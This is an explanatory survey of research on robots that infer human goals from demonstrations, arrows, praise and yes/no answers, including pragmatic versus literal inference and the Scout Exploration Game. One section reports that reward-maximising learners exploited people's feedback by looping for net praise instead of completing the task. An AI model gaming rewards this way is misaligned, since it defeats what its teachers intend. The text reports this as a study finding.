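Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairings always come out in this order, with ties allowed:

payoff(pedagogic human, pragmatic robot) ≥ payoff(pedagogic human, literal robot) ≥ payoff(literal human, literal robot) ≥ payoff(literal human, pragmatic robot)

The proof has one step for each inequality.

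1. The pragmatic robot is the best possible response to the pedagogic human, so the literal robot cannot do better with that human.
2. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does.
3. The literal robot is the best possible response to the literal human, so the pragmatic robot cannot do better with that human.

The theorem holds for any game in which the person and the robot share a payoff, whether that is the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's guess. It assumes that each robot responds as well as possible to the human it expects. It requires less of the pedagogic human, who may teach badly as long as the result with a literal robot is no worse than if they had not tried to teach. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen, the success rates with noisy cooks follow the same order.

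A literal robot that is wrong about its user therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot that is wrong about its user. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption may be the safer one. But the choice between them also depends on how often each robot will be right. In the park, the pragmatic robot gains 0.5 when the person teaches and loses 0.25 when they do not, so it does better on average than the literal robot if more than a third of users teach. Different gains and losses would change that threshold.

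### The literal robot keeps up

With the real routes, one prediction held. The pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people playing for points than the literal robot was with demonstrators.

Surprisingly, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot when paired with the demonstrators, the people it was designed for. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not prove that literal robots are better with people who are trying to teach. But the advantage that the theory predicted did not appear, and in this sample the literal robot did at least as well with either group.

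When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with programs that followed the pedagogic model, the pragmatic robot did better, as expected. So the problem was that real people differed from the model. The theorem is still valid, but its first step applies only to a robot that responds as well as possible to its actual teacher, and this robot was optimized for a simulated one.

### Some of the demonstrators were not teaching

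Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people Ho and colleagues had asked to teach were not always teaching. They checked which model better fitted each person's moves. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of those playing for points, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of those asked to teach. The researchers then simulated a group in which 70 percent followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

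Another model assumes that each person mixes the two styles, with a probability α that any given move is a teaching move. The single value of α that best fitted the whole group was 0.5. When every simulated person had this value, the pragmatic robot was still right 97 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 90 percent when the simulated people had the values fitted to individual participants. This is probably because the individual values tended to fall into two clusters. Someone who teaches half the time still makes several teaching moves on the way to the goal, but the robot may misread the whole route of someone who hardly teaches at all.

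Even an α of 0.01 or 0.99 fitted the demonstrators far better than either pure model, probably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to certain moves, so one such move drastically lowers its score for the entire route. For the same reason, a single unexpected step can lead a robot that relies on a pure model to nearly rule out the correct answer.

Other analyses of the tile experiment also suggest that people teach to different degrees. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) measured how much better a teaching model explained each person's moves than a model without teaching. This improvement score averaged 13.5 among the demonstrators and 3.5 among the players, but the demonstrators' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8.

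In another experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, participants had to reach one of three possible goals, and some routes made it clearer which goal they were heading for. For the two goals where this mattered, people asked to show the goal to a partner took the clearer route in about 61 percent of rounds, compared with 35 percent for people who only had to reach it. Even people whose only task was to show the goal often took the less clear route.

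This variation explains only part of the result. In the simulations, a pragmatic robot with 90 percent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one, but with real people it did not. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to other, unknown ways people depart from the model, which seem to harm a literal robot less. One possible cause is the choice of settings. Milli and Dragan took theirs from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, who picked values that made simulated routes look like human ones. Those values may not be the best for working out which colours are safe.

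### Better predictions, worse inferences

Giving the pragmatic robot a more realistic model of its user did not improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan tried this with the mixed model, which predicted the demonstrators' moves far better than the pure model did.

A small invented data set of nine observations shows how this can happen. A person has either goal A or goal B and can take one of three actions, called left, middle and right. Two models give the probability of each action for each goal.

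| True goal | Action | Times observed | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A | middle | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | middle | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | right | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

We measure how well a model predicts the nine actions by multiplying the probabilities it gives them. Model 1 scores four times as high as model 2, and its probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly.

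To measure inference, we start with equal probabilities for A and B, apply Bayes' rule to each action, and multiply together the probabilities that the robot gives to the true goals. Left always means A and right always means B in both models, so only the three middle actions make a difference. With model 1, the robot gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after a middle action, and the product is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.125. With model 2, it gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3, and the product is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148. The model that predicts worse infers better. (Milli and Dragan's printed product has one factor of 2/3 too many, which would reverse the result, but their nine observations give 0.148.)

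Model 2 loses most of its predictive score on the right-hand action, to which it assigns too low a probability. That error doesn't harm the inference, because only someone with goal B ever goes right. Similarly, a robot watching the coloured tiles could improve its predictions by learning how often people double back, without getting better at telling whether orange is safe.

The example also depends on a second error. The robot assumes that A and B are equally common, although B occurs twice as often as A in the data. With the correct starting probabilities, the robot would score 0.148 with model 1 and 0.128 with model 2, so the better predictor would also give the better inference. In the tile experiment, everyone played all eight reward functions, so the robot was right to start with equal probabilities. The example proves that better prediction does not guarantee better inference, but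 a wrong starting belief cannot explain the tile result.

A designer could instead fit the model directly to the task of inferring goals. Milli and Dragan point out that this is much harder to compute, because the score for each observation then involves every possible goal, not just the true one.

### People as pragmatic observers

Human observers seem to gain a little from knowing that a demonstration is meant to teach. In a 2018 study, Ho and colleagues showed the 464 recorded routes, eight from each of the 58 participants, to new people, who judged whether each colour was safe. They told half of these observers that the person on the screen was trying to show them the colours. Being told this multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.14, while watching someone who had actually been asked to teach multiplied them by 1.5. As in the simulated kitchen, most of the benefit came from the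 teaching and less from how the observer interpreted it.

The instruction did not help observers significantly more with real demonstrators than with people playing for points. If observers had been drawing finer conclusions from deliberate signals, we would expect the instruction to help mainly with the demonstrators. It may just have made observers watch more carefully, but the whole effect is so small that a difference between the two cases would be hard to detect.

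In the 2020 paper, Ho and colleagues also gave the routes to literal and pragmatic computer observers and reported a pattern that broadly resembled the human one. This seems to conflict with Milli and Dragan's result, but the two teams scored the observers differently. Ho and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer for each colour separately, while Milli and Dragan counted how often the single most probable reward function was the true one. A robot can be fairly sure about each colour and still often get one of the three wrong. The medium may also matter, since human teachers did help a pragmatic learner in a later experiment where they taught with arrows.

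### Helping people teach

Milli and Dragan suggest that designers could help people become better teachers instead of building robots with more elaborate assumptions about people. The second step of the proof supports this, because a person who teaches a literal robot well can only improve the result. Simple robots may even have an advantage if people can more easily work out how to teach them.

Callaghan and colleagues' card-sorting learner, which told teachers what they seemed to be teaching, is one encouraging case. Hou, Eiben and colleagues (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, tried to guide people by controlling the order of the robot's requests. Using a joystick, 26 people showed a simulated robot arm how to push a cube past an obstacle. They chose the starting positions for their first ten demonstrations, and the robot chose them for the next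 ten. For one group, the robot started the cube near its destination and gradually moved the start farther away. For the other, an existing algorithm chose the starting positions where it was most uncertain. Afterwards, everyone chose their own starting positions again, first for the same task and then for a new one with an extra obstacle.

| Median result | Requests from easy to hard | Requests where the robot was uncertain |
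|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts during guidance | 5 | 11 |
| Robot's success rate after guidance, same task | 90% | 0% |
| Robot's success rate, new task | 45% | 0% |

The people with the easy-to-hard robot also needed less than half as much time for the guided lessons. But much of the gap in success rates may come from the algorithms rather than the teaching, because each group's demonstrations trained a different algorithm. When Hou and colleagues gave both algorithms demonstrations by the same expert, the easy-to-hard algorithm learned the first task perfectly, while the other succeeded only about 40 percent of the time.

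The change within each group is more informative. The median improvement from before guidance to after it was 15 percentage points with the easy-to-hard robot and zero with the other robot. The 15 points may partly reflect practice with the joystick, since no group repeated the task without guidance.

The questionnaires give more direct evidence about the teaching. Eight of the 13 people in the easy-to-hard group noticed that the robot was moving from easier to harder cases, and seven said they had done the same when teaching. Only one person in the other group noticed that the robot was asking about places where it lacked confidence. So people can learn a teaching strategy from a robot's requests when they recognise the order of those requests. But the robot in this study was learning a movement, and a strategy for choosing starting positions may not carry over to showing how much speed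 matters compared with safety.

People's beliefs about how a robot learns also affect how they teach it. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) examined 20 earlier studies and compared when the robot updated its knowledge with what the teacher could see of those updates. Teachers tend to expect a pupil to change during the lesson, as a child would, but many robots update only after the session or at fixed points within it. In some of the studies, the robot learned nothing, but its gaze and scripted reactions still led people to exaggerate their movements and adjust their timing.

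The comparison is preliminary, because Dallas and colleagues ran no experiment and took their 20 studies from the reference list of a single article. The studies also differ in many respects besides the timing of the updates. Still, if people teach in response to what a robot appears to learn, the share of users who teach is not fixed, so a designer cannot measure it once and build it into the model. The demonstrators on the coloured tiles never saw a learner react. Visible reactions might have led more of them to teach, or led them to stop too soon if the learner wrongly appeared to have understood. Dallas and colleagues therefore recommend that a robot's signals match what it has learned.

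## Teaching a reward map with arrows: learning from what was not chosen

If three colours are each either safe or dangerous, there are eight possible reward functions, and a robot can keep a probability for each. A five-by-five map on which every tile is good, bad or neutral has 3²⁵ possible versions, or about 847 billion. If a tile's reward can be any number, no table can list the possibilities. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, applied pragmatic reasoning to such problems. Their learner keeps a single estimate of all the weights, which on the map are the tiles' rewards, and adjusts it after every example. This takes far less computation than a table of probabilities, but a single estimate does not show how sure the learner is.

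### The ordinary step

On the map, an example is an arrow on a tile that tells the learner which way to go from there. The loss is a number for how badly the learner's current weights explain the arrow. Here it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Boltzmann model gives to a move in the arrow's direction, so an arrow that the learner already expected has a low loss. The gradient, written g, is the direction in which a change in the weights would raise the loss fastest, and its length shows how steep the rise is. A naive learner moves the weights the opposite way:

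new weights = old weights − η × g(chosen arrow)

The learning rate η sets the step size. The naive learner corresponds to the literal robot, and it would make the same adjustment if the arrow had been chosen at random.

In an invented example, the learner values one tile on the left of the map and one on the right at 0 each. The person can choose an arrow from neutral ground onto the left tile or one onto the right tile, and chooses the left. The learner compares each step with staying on neutral ground, which is worth 0. If η and the rationality coefficient for moves are both 1, the naive learner raises the left tile to 0.5 and leaves the right tile at 0.

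### A teacher who looks for the most helpful example

To learn from the choice itself, the learner needs a model of how a helpful teacher chooses. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, had described such a teacher. It is a program that knows the true weights and teaches them to another program one example at a time, while the learner just takes the ordinary step. Each step changes the learner's distance from the truth as follows:

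new squared distance = old squared distance + η² × difficulty − 2η × usefulness

The difficulty of an example is the squared length of its gradient. A difficult example produces a long step, which may carry the learner past the truth. An example is more useful the further its step moves the learner in the direction of the truth. The teacher picks the example that most reduces the learner's distance from the truth. When Liu and colleagues used this method to teach a program to distinguish handwritten digits, the teacher tended to start with easy digits and move on to harder ones.

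A teacher often has no access to the learner's weights, so Liu and colleagues also designed teachers that need less information. One of these uses only the learner's score for each example, and estimates an example's usefulness as the loss under the learner's current weights minus the loss under the true weights. If the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped), this estimate is never too high.

Yuan and colleagues gave this formula to the learner. The learner does not know the true weights, but it can calculate how much each arrow on offer would help if a given set of candidate weights were true. It then assumes the teacher chooses an arrow according to the Boltzmann model, with each arrow's help as its value. The help is 2η × estimated usefulness − η² × difficulty, and β is the rationality coefficient for the teacher's choice.

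### Comparing the chosen arrow with the others

The teacher-aware learner looks for weights that explain both the arrow's direction and the teacher's decision to pick that arrow. This adds one term to the ordinary step:

new weights = old weights − η × g(chosen arrow) − 2βη² × (g(chosen arrow) − average g)

The average g is taken over the gradients of all the arrows on offer, including the chosen one, each weighted by the probability that the teacher would have picked that arrow. In practice, the learner takes the ordinary step first, then calculates the correction from the updated weights. A later version of the rule, for a team of robot scouts, compares proposals that the user accepted with those the user rejected.

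In the example with two tiles, the results depend on β:

| β | Left tile | Right tile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive learner) | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.39 |
| 5 | 0.88 | −0.50 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

With β at 1 or 5, the learner lowers its estimate of the right tile even without direct feedback about that tile, because a teacher who knew it was valuable would have had more reason to choose the other arrow. With β at 20, the correction almost disappears. After the ordinary step, the learner already gives the left arrow a probability close to 1, so the teacher's choice of that arrow adds almost no information.

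### What the theorem guarantees

Yuan and colleagues proved that, under several conditions, the correction can leave the learner at least as close to the truth as the ordinary step alone. The chosen example must be the most helpful one according to the learner's model of the teacher. After the ordinary step, another step on the chosen example must lead further towards the truth than a step on the runner-up would. The gradients must stay below some fixed size, and β must be large enough.

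The condition on β makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. As β grows, the correction shrinks towards zero, as in the last row of the table, and the proof relies on this to keep the correction from overshooting. So the theorem guarantees only that the aware learner will do no worse than the naive one. A second result extends this guarantee to a series of lessons, up to a small error. It requires that each batch of examples covers the full range well, and that a learner who is closer to the truth than another stays closer after each has received its best example.

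People can break the first condition just by choosing an arrow the model ranks second. They might work across the map row by row, or prefer arrows close to the last one they picked. Even an excellent teacher can break it. The model assumes the teacher picks whatever helps most at the current step, and Yuan and colleagues cite a proof that this is not the best way to teach over many steps.

The theorem also assumes a convex loss that depends on a weighted sum of the example's own features. The loss for an arrow does not generally have this form, because it depends on the best route from there across the rest of the map.

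The method worked well when the teachers were programs. Yuan and colleagues tested it on number prediction, image classification, simplifying equations and eight-by-eight reward maps, offering the teacher 20 examples at each step. Within 2,000 steps, the aware learner had settled on good weights, while in most tasks the naive learner had made limited progress with the same kind of teacher. The aware learner did better than the naive one even when it could compare the chosen example with only one of the others.

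The researchers also tried a hostile teacher, which always picked the least helpful example. The naive learner barely improved, but the aware learner, which knew the teacher was hostile and so used a negative β, still learned steadily. A learner with a correct model of the teacher can therefore learn even from unhelpful choices.

### Twenty students and ten arrows

To test whether the model also suits human teachers, Yuan and colleagues recruited 20 university students, ten women and ten men. Each student taught the learner five maps, each with five rows of five tiles. Red tiles were good, blue tiles bad and white tiles neutral. At every step, the program drew arrows on ten randomly chosen tiles, one on each, and the student chose the arrow they thought would help the learner most.

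The students taught every map twice, once to a naive learner and once to an aware one, in random order. Both learners started from the same estimates. Throughout each lesson, the screen showed the learner's current reward map and the moves it would probably make, so the students could see what it had learned.

The aware learner did significantly better on all three measures (p < 0.01). The rewards it learned were closer to the true ones, its moves were more like those of someone who knew the map, and it collected more reward. It did less well when students taught it than when a program did, which is unsurprising because it used the same model for both and the students may not have chosen arrows consistently.

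Yuan and colleagues also replaced the students with a program that picked arrows at random. The aware learner then had no advantage over the naive one, and its results varied much more. The two-tile example shows why. If the program happens to pick the left arrow, the aware learner lowers its reward estimate for the right tile, even though a random pick is not evidence against that tile. When the program later picks the right arrow, the learner raises its estimate for the right tile and lowers the one for the left. Yuan and colleagues call this over-interpretation. It would also happen with a distracted user who clicks the nearest arrow to make the robot continue.

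The random teacher also helps to rule out longer steps as the only reason for the students' results. The correction makes the learner move further in the direction of the chosen arrow, from 0.50 to 0.80 in the example, and this alone may make it improve faster. But longer steps should also have given it some advantage with random arrows, and they did not, so the students' choices must have contained information that the learner could use.

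The experiment was small, and Yuan and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. Teaching was the students' only task. They also reacted to what they saw on the screen, so the two learners may have received different arrows. The result therefore reflects both the benefit of a better interpretation and any difference in how the students taught.

### Why the coloured tiles gave a different answer

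With the coloured tiles, Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot did no better than the literal one, even when people were trying to teach. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Coloured tiles | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot estimates | Which of eight reward functions is true | A reward for each of 25 tiles |
| What the person chooses | A whole route, move by move | One arrow from ten |
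| What the person sees of the learner | Nothing | Its current map, after every arrow |
| What counts as success | Naming the exact reward function | Coming closer to the true rewards and earning more |

It probably matters that the learner in the arrow task knows exactly which nine arrows the student passed over. A robot that watches a person's route has to infer which other routes the person might have considered, and it can get these wrong. Yuan and colleagues expect their method to suit robots that offer users a fixed menu of instructions, because such a robot can compare the user's choice with everything else on the menu.

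The method is harder to use when people do not choose from a fixed set of options. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews systems in which people correct a computer's outline of an organ or a plant root by marking a few points. The aware learner's rule depends on what each alternative example would have taught it. With only a few points marked, the learner lacks the correct labels for the rest of the image, so it usually cannot make the comparison. A similar difficulty arises when a user can interrupt a robot at any moment with any remark.

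The results also depend on how success is measured. In the arrow study, a learner gets credit for moving most of the way towards the right rewards, whereas Milli and Dragan counted only exact answers.

The two results are therefore compatible. Pragmatic interpretation can help when people choose from a short, known list and can see what the learner has understood, but it does not help when the teacher chooses at random. Neither study shows which difference between the tasks matters most, because no experiment has changed them one at a time.

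### Rewards as messages

An arrow is clearly an instruction, but much of the feedback robots receive is praise or criticism of what they just did. A robot could treat praise as a reward to collect, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, or as a message about which actions are correct. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people intend their feedback as a reward or as a message when they teach.

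Participants trained a virtual dog on a grid of three by three tiles. The dog had to walk from the bottom left corner up two tiles and then right two tiles into a house, without entering the four garden tiles. Suppose an owner gives 0.5 points of praise for every correct step and 0.5 points of scolding for every wrong one. A dog that treats this feedback as information about which steps are correct learns the path. A dog that maximizes its points can do better by walking up, up and right, then down through the garden and back to the start. Four steps in this loop receive praise, including the one out of the garden, and two receive scolding, so the dog gains one point per loop without ever entering the house.

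The researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle. An owner who meant the points as an incentive should avoid creating one. In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 steps, each taken by a different dog, on a scale from an electric shock (minus 1) to treats (plus 1). Thirty-six of them created at least one positive reward cycle. The long loop through the garden earned 1.20 points on average.

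The type of reward made no clear difference. In a follow-up, 36 of 40 people created such a cycle when the scale ran from shocks to biscuits, and 35 of 40 did when it contained only scolding and praise. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval without imposing any loss on the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss.

People might start with generous praise and withdraw it once the dog has learned. Ho and colleagues tested this with a dog programmed to improve no matter what the participant did. After two perfect days, the average reward for the long loop was still 0.67 points among 37 participants. After seven perfect days, in a second group of 41, it was 0.19 and no longer clearly different from zero. People still praised the correct steps along the way, but less than before. The seven-day result is weaker evidence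 against the incentive theory, although shorter loops could still have earned the dog a net reward.

The strongest evidence comes from three experiments with 180 people each, in which the learners actually responded to the feedback. Each participant taught one of six learning programs. Four tried to collect as much reward as possible, and two treated feedback as a message about which actions were correct. Both programs that treated feedback as a message learned the whole task. The reward-collecting programs also learned to stay on the path, but they tended to go back and forth on it instead of entering the house. The pattern was the same when the learner never made random moves and when it was a virtual child instead of a dog.

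In simulations, the reward-collecting programs all learned the task when a programmed teacher gave a large reward for entering the house and none for the steps before it. But the participants did not switch to this strategy when they saw the learner going round in circles. They reduced their praise for the intermediate steps no more than people teaching the message-reading programs did. In the first of the three experiments, they even gave slightly more praise to the programs that were best at exploiting it. Designers therefore cannot count on users to notice that a robot is misinterpreting their feedback and change how they give it.

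These results support treating approval as communication, but they do not show that people choose their signals as carefully as a pragmatic robot assumes. The programs that interpreted feedback as messages only needed people to reward correct actions and punish incorrect ones. They did not infer anything from a person giving praise when they could have given a treat.

People also followed different rules when giving feedback. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 participants rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, while 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. The other eight fell into smaller groups. A robot that assumes the first rule would conclude from the second group's praise that moving away from the house was correct.

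## The Scout Exploration Game: inferring the weights of four goals

The students who taught with arrows had no other task, and nothing happened on the map while they thought. Yuan and colleagues later applied the same kind of learning to a task that continues while the robots learn. In their Scout Exploration Game, three robot scouts cross dangerous ground under a human commander, who can answer each proposal only with yes or no. The scouts must infer from these answers how much each of four goals matters to the commander.

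### The rules

The map is a 20-by-20 grid of tiles, with the base in the bottom right corner and the destination in the top left. Any tile may hold a device, and nobody knows what is there until a scout comes close enough to look. The scouts have to find a safe path while pursuing four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices that may be bombs, exploring tiles, and collecting resources, which appear as gold bricks.

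Before the game begins, the program gives the commander four percentages that add up to 100, one for each goal. There are seven possible sets: in four, one goal dominates; in two, two goals matter equally; and in the last, every goal except resources has weight. The scouts never see these percentages, but the researchers know them and can measure exactly how close the scouts' estimates are, which is impossible when people follow their own wishes. However, commanders may apply assigned values less surely than their own.

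The commander cannot steer the scouts and sees only the parts of the map they have revealed. The scouts can move and defuse bombs, but only the commander knows whether defusing a bomb is worth a detour.

The game is too large to solve by listing every possibility. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the scouts face about 10¹²⁶ possible courses of play, compared with 10¹²³ in chess. The commander has far fewer possible sequences of answers, roughly 10¹⁶, because three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways in each of about 18 rounds.

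### One round, from observation to movement

Each round starts with readings from the scouts' sensors, which are not perfectly reliable. The scouts use these readings to update their shared belief about what each tile holds.

The features of a plan are the state of the four goals at the end of the game if the scouts follow it. Since much of the map is unknown, the program samples several possible maps from the scouts' belief about it, simulates the plan on each one and averages the results. If a route would leave the scouts with 70 percent of their time on one sampled map and 50 percent on another, where a wall blocks the way, its time feature is 0.6. The scouts then choose the plan with the highest score under their current weights.

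Yuan and colleagues count (20 × 20)³, or 64 million, possible plans for the group, so the program uses rules of thumb to make a shorter list and picks the best plan from it.

Each scout now proposes its part of the plan to the commander, who accepts or rejects the three proposals one by one. The scouts use the answers to revise their weights. A scout follows an accepted proposal as far as the terrain allows. If its proposal was rejected, it gets a new plan based on the revised weights. Then all three scouts move, and the next round can begin.

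The scouts may propose only once per round. Otherwise a commander could in effect control the scouts remotely by refusing until the right route came up, and they would have little need to learn the weights. When the scouts don't need an answer, they skip the proposals and act on their latest estimate.

### From an answer to new weights

To interpret an answer, the scouts compare what the group could achieve with the proposal and without it. They add up the features of all the group plans on their list that include the proposal, and do the same for the plans that leave it out. The Boltzmann model then gives the probability that the commander accepts:

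P(accept) = exp(β₁ × w·f_with) / (exp(β₁ × w·f_with) + exp(β₁ × w·f_without))

Here w stands for the four weights, and w·f means each weight multiplied by its feature, all added up. Dividing the top and the bottom by the top leaves a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₁ × w·d)), where d = f_with − f_without

Only the difference d matters. If the group would explore equally many tiles with or without the proposal, the answer carries no direct evidence about the weight on exploration. (The printed formula uses sums instead of averages, so the difference is easiest to interpret when the list holds about as many plans with the proposal as without it.)

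The scouts assume that the commander judges each proposal separately, so they multiply the three probabilities. This can go wrong when two scouts want to investigate the same circuit. A commander who thinks one scout is enough will accept one proposal and refuse the other, and the scouts will read the refusal as evidence that bombs matter less.

The learning step moves the weights in the direction that makes the commander's answers more probable. Taking the logarithm of the probability and differentiating it gives a simple gradient:

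g = β₁ × sum over the proposals of (answer − P(accept)) × d

An acceptance counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. Each answer therefore pushes the weights along the proposal's feature difference, and pushes harder the less the scouts expected it. If they were 95 percent sure of an acceptance, getting one hardly moves the weights. The literal step is

new weights = old weights + η × g

where η is the learning rate. The sign is plus because the scouts are climbing towards a higher probability, whereas the arrow learner was descending towards a lower loss.

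Suppose that in the first round, when all four weights are 0.25, a scout proposes to hurry past a suspicious circuit and pick up some gold. The feature difference is (0.4, −0.6, 0, 0.2) for time, bombs, exploration and resources, respectively. The commander says no. Both Boltzmann constants are 1 and the learning rate is 0.5.

With equal weights the gains and losses cancel, so the scouts had assigned acceptance a probability of exactly one half. The gradient is minus one half of the feature difference, or (−0.2, 0.3, 0, −0.1), and the literal step adds half of this gradient to the weights.

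| | Time | Bombs | Exploration | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Feature difference of the rejected proposal | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Weights after the literal step | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Weights after the pragmatic term | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

### The answer the commander did not give

The last row comes from the teacher-aware rule of the arrow experiment, with the unchosen answers in place of the unchosen arrows. The scouts imagine a commander who knows how a literal scout would react to each answer, and who tends to pick the one that brings the scout's weights closest to the true ones:

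Q(answer) ∝ exp(−β₂ × squared distance between the weights after that answer and the true weights)

They then ask which true weights would make the actual answer likely under Q. In the derivative, the starting weights and the true weights cancel, and what remains is a comparison of gradients:

pragmatic term = 2β₂η² × (g for the actual answer − average g over all possible answers)

The average still depends on the true weights, because Q determines how much each possible answer counts. The scouts don't know the true weights, so they use the result of the literal step instead. In the example, a refusal therefore leads exactly to the assumed true weights, while an acceptance would have led to (0.35, 0.10, 0.25, 0.30), at a squared distance of 0.14 from them. Under Q, the refusal then has a probability of about 53 percent, and the average gradient is close to zero, at (−0.014, 0.021, 0, −0.007).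 Subtracting this average from the actual gradient and multiplying by 2 × 1 × 0.25 gives (−0.09, 0.14, 0, −0.05), which turns the literal result into the last row of the table.

This substitution makes every answer the commander gives look like the most helpful one available, because the literal step for that answer defines the supposed truth. The scouts therefore cannot detect a careless commander, and they take the longer step even when the commander is careless.

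For a single yes-or-no question, the pragmatic term only lengthens the step. The gradients for yes and no point in opposite directions along the same line, so the difference between them also lies on that line. In the example, the term adds 93 percent of the literal step, so a literal scout with a learning rate of 0.97 instead of 0.5 would have ended up with the same weights. The result makes sense because someone who hears "no" already knows that the speaker didn't say "yes".

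With three proposals, the commander could have given seven other answers, and the pragmatic term can also change the direction of the step. Suppose the commander accepts proposals A and B, after the scouts had put the probability of acceptance at 90 percent for A and 50 percent for B. The literal step multiplies A's feature difference by 0.1 and B's by 0.5. In the pragmatic term, each factor is the probability under Q that the commander would have given the opposite answer. When the possible updates lie close together, Q is nearly even, so both factors are close to 0.5. The combined step therefore leans further towards A than the literal one.

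Giving the acceptance extra weight is an improvement if the commander accepted A partly to confirm that the scouts are on the right track, as a teacher might. If the commander was only judging plans, the acceptance gave the scouts little new information and does not deserve the extra weight.

### Keeping the weights in proportion

The feature difference in the example adds up to zero, so the new weights still add up to 1. Most feature differences do not add up to zero, and a large step can make a weight negative. After each update, the scouts therefore project the weights back to values that are positive and add up to 1. The usual projection picks the closest such values.

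If the commander rejects the same kind of proposal again in the next round, the two terms together move the weights to (−0.12, 0.81, 0.25, 0.06). The projection then raises the weight on time to just above zero and takes about 0.04 from each of the others, giving roughly (0, 0.77, 0.21, 0.02). Neither refusal concerned exploration, but its weight falls from 0.25 to 0.21 because the weights are treated as shares of a whole.

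### One refusal, many possible commanders

Two refusals have now persuaded the scouts that time is worthless to this commander. But a commander who gives time and bombs a weight of 0.5 each would have refused as well, because the proposal loses more on bombs (0.6) than it gains on time (0.4). A perfectly consistent commander refuses whenever

0.6 × weight on bombs > 0.4 × weight on time + 0.2 × weight on resources

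A person who cares only about bombs meets this condition, and so does a person whose weights are 0.80 on exploration, 0.10 on bombs and 0.05 on each of the other two goals. If all sets of weights are equally likely beforehand, 45 percent of them are consistent with the refusal.

Real commanders are not perfectly consistent, so their feedback cannot rule out any set of weights. With β₁ at 1, a commander who cares only about bombs refuses the proposal 65 percent of the time, and one who cares only about time refuses it 40 percent of the time. One refusal therefore multiplies the odds that the commander is the first kind rather than the second by only about 1.6.

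The learning step selects one of these possibilities by moving the weights along the feature difference. It leaves the exploration weight at 0.25 because the answer gives no reason to change it, but the answer doesn't show that 0.25 is right. To correct such guesses, the scouts need answers about proposals with other trade-offs. Because the four weights sum to 1, only three can vary independently, so three proposals with sufficiently different feature differences can, in principle, provide information about all the weights in one round. If all three scouts propose to save time but do worse on bombs, the commander's answers mostly provide the same information.

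Even then, the scouts can't tell from a yes or a no why the commander gave it. The commander may have refused because the route looked unsafe, another scout was closer, or the gold was not worth the detour, but the scouts attribute any refusal to the four weights.

### Best plan or best question

A robot could learn more from such limited answers by choosing its proposals carefully. The standard measure of a good question is mutual information, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the weights. Suppose the scouts think their commander is equally likely to want speed or to want bombs investigated.

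| Proposal | Speed commander accepts | Bomb commander accepts | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a path that suits both | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Hurry past a circuit | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Make a detour that neither has a view on | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The scouts would learn nothing from the answer to the last proposal. They can't predict it at all, but knowing which commander they serve wouldn't help them predict it. They can learn only from the proposal that the two commanders would answer differently.

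Yuan and colleagues decided against choosing the proposals with the most expected information. They argue that the scouts are usually also most uncertain about these proposals, so a commander who keeps seeing them will think the scouts unreliable and misjudge what they have learned. The scouts instead propose the plan they currently consider best. If all three proposals ignore the suspicious devices even though bombs matter, the commander can see what is wrong and correct it. This fits the rest of the method, which assumes that the commander picks helpful answers and so needs to know roughly what the scouts currently believe.

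Under this policy, the scouts will not find out which of two sets of weights is right as long as both lead to the same best plan, because the commander will accept that plan either way. This happens often. It is harmless on the part of the map they are crossing, but the two sets may lead to different plans further on.

Experiments with robot arms partly support the worry about misleading questions. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that already knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question may compare a movement that stays low and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and doesn't. Someone watching will think the robot is still confused about stacking.

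One remedy is to score each question by how much information the robot expects to gain and how well the question reveals what the robot has learned. The second score is based on the assumption that people will think the robot is unsure about the features that differ between the options. In an online test with 50 people, participants correctly judged from the questions alone which preferences the robot was unsure about. In simulation, questions chosen only for information revealed no more about the robot's knowledge than random questions did, and the robot learned no faster from questions chosen only to reveal its knowledge than from random ones. Questions chosen with the combined score did well on both measures, although the simulated people interpreted them using the same model the robot used to choose them.

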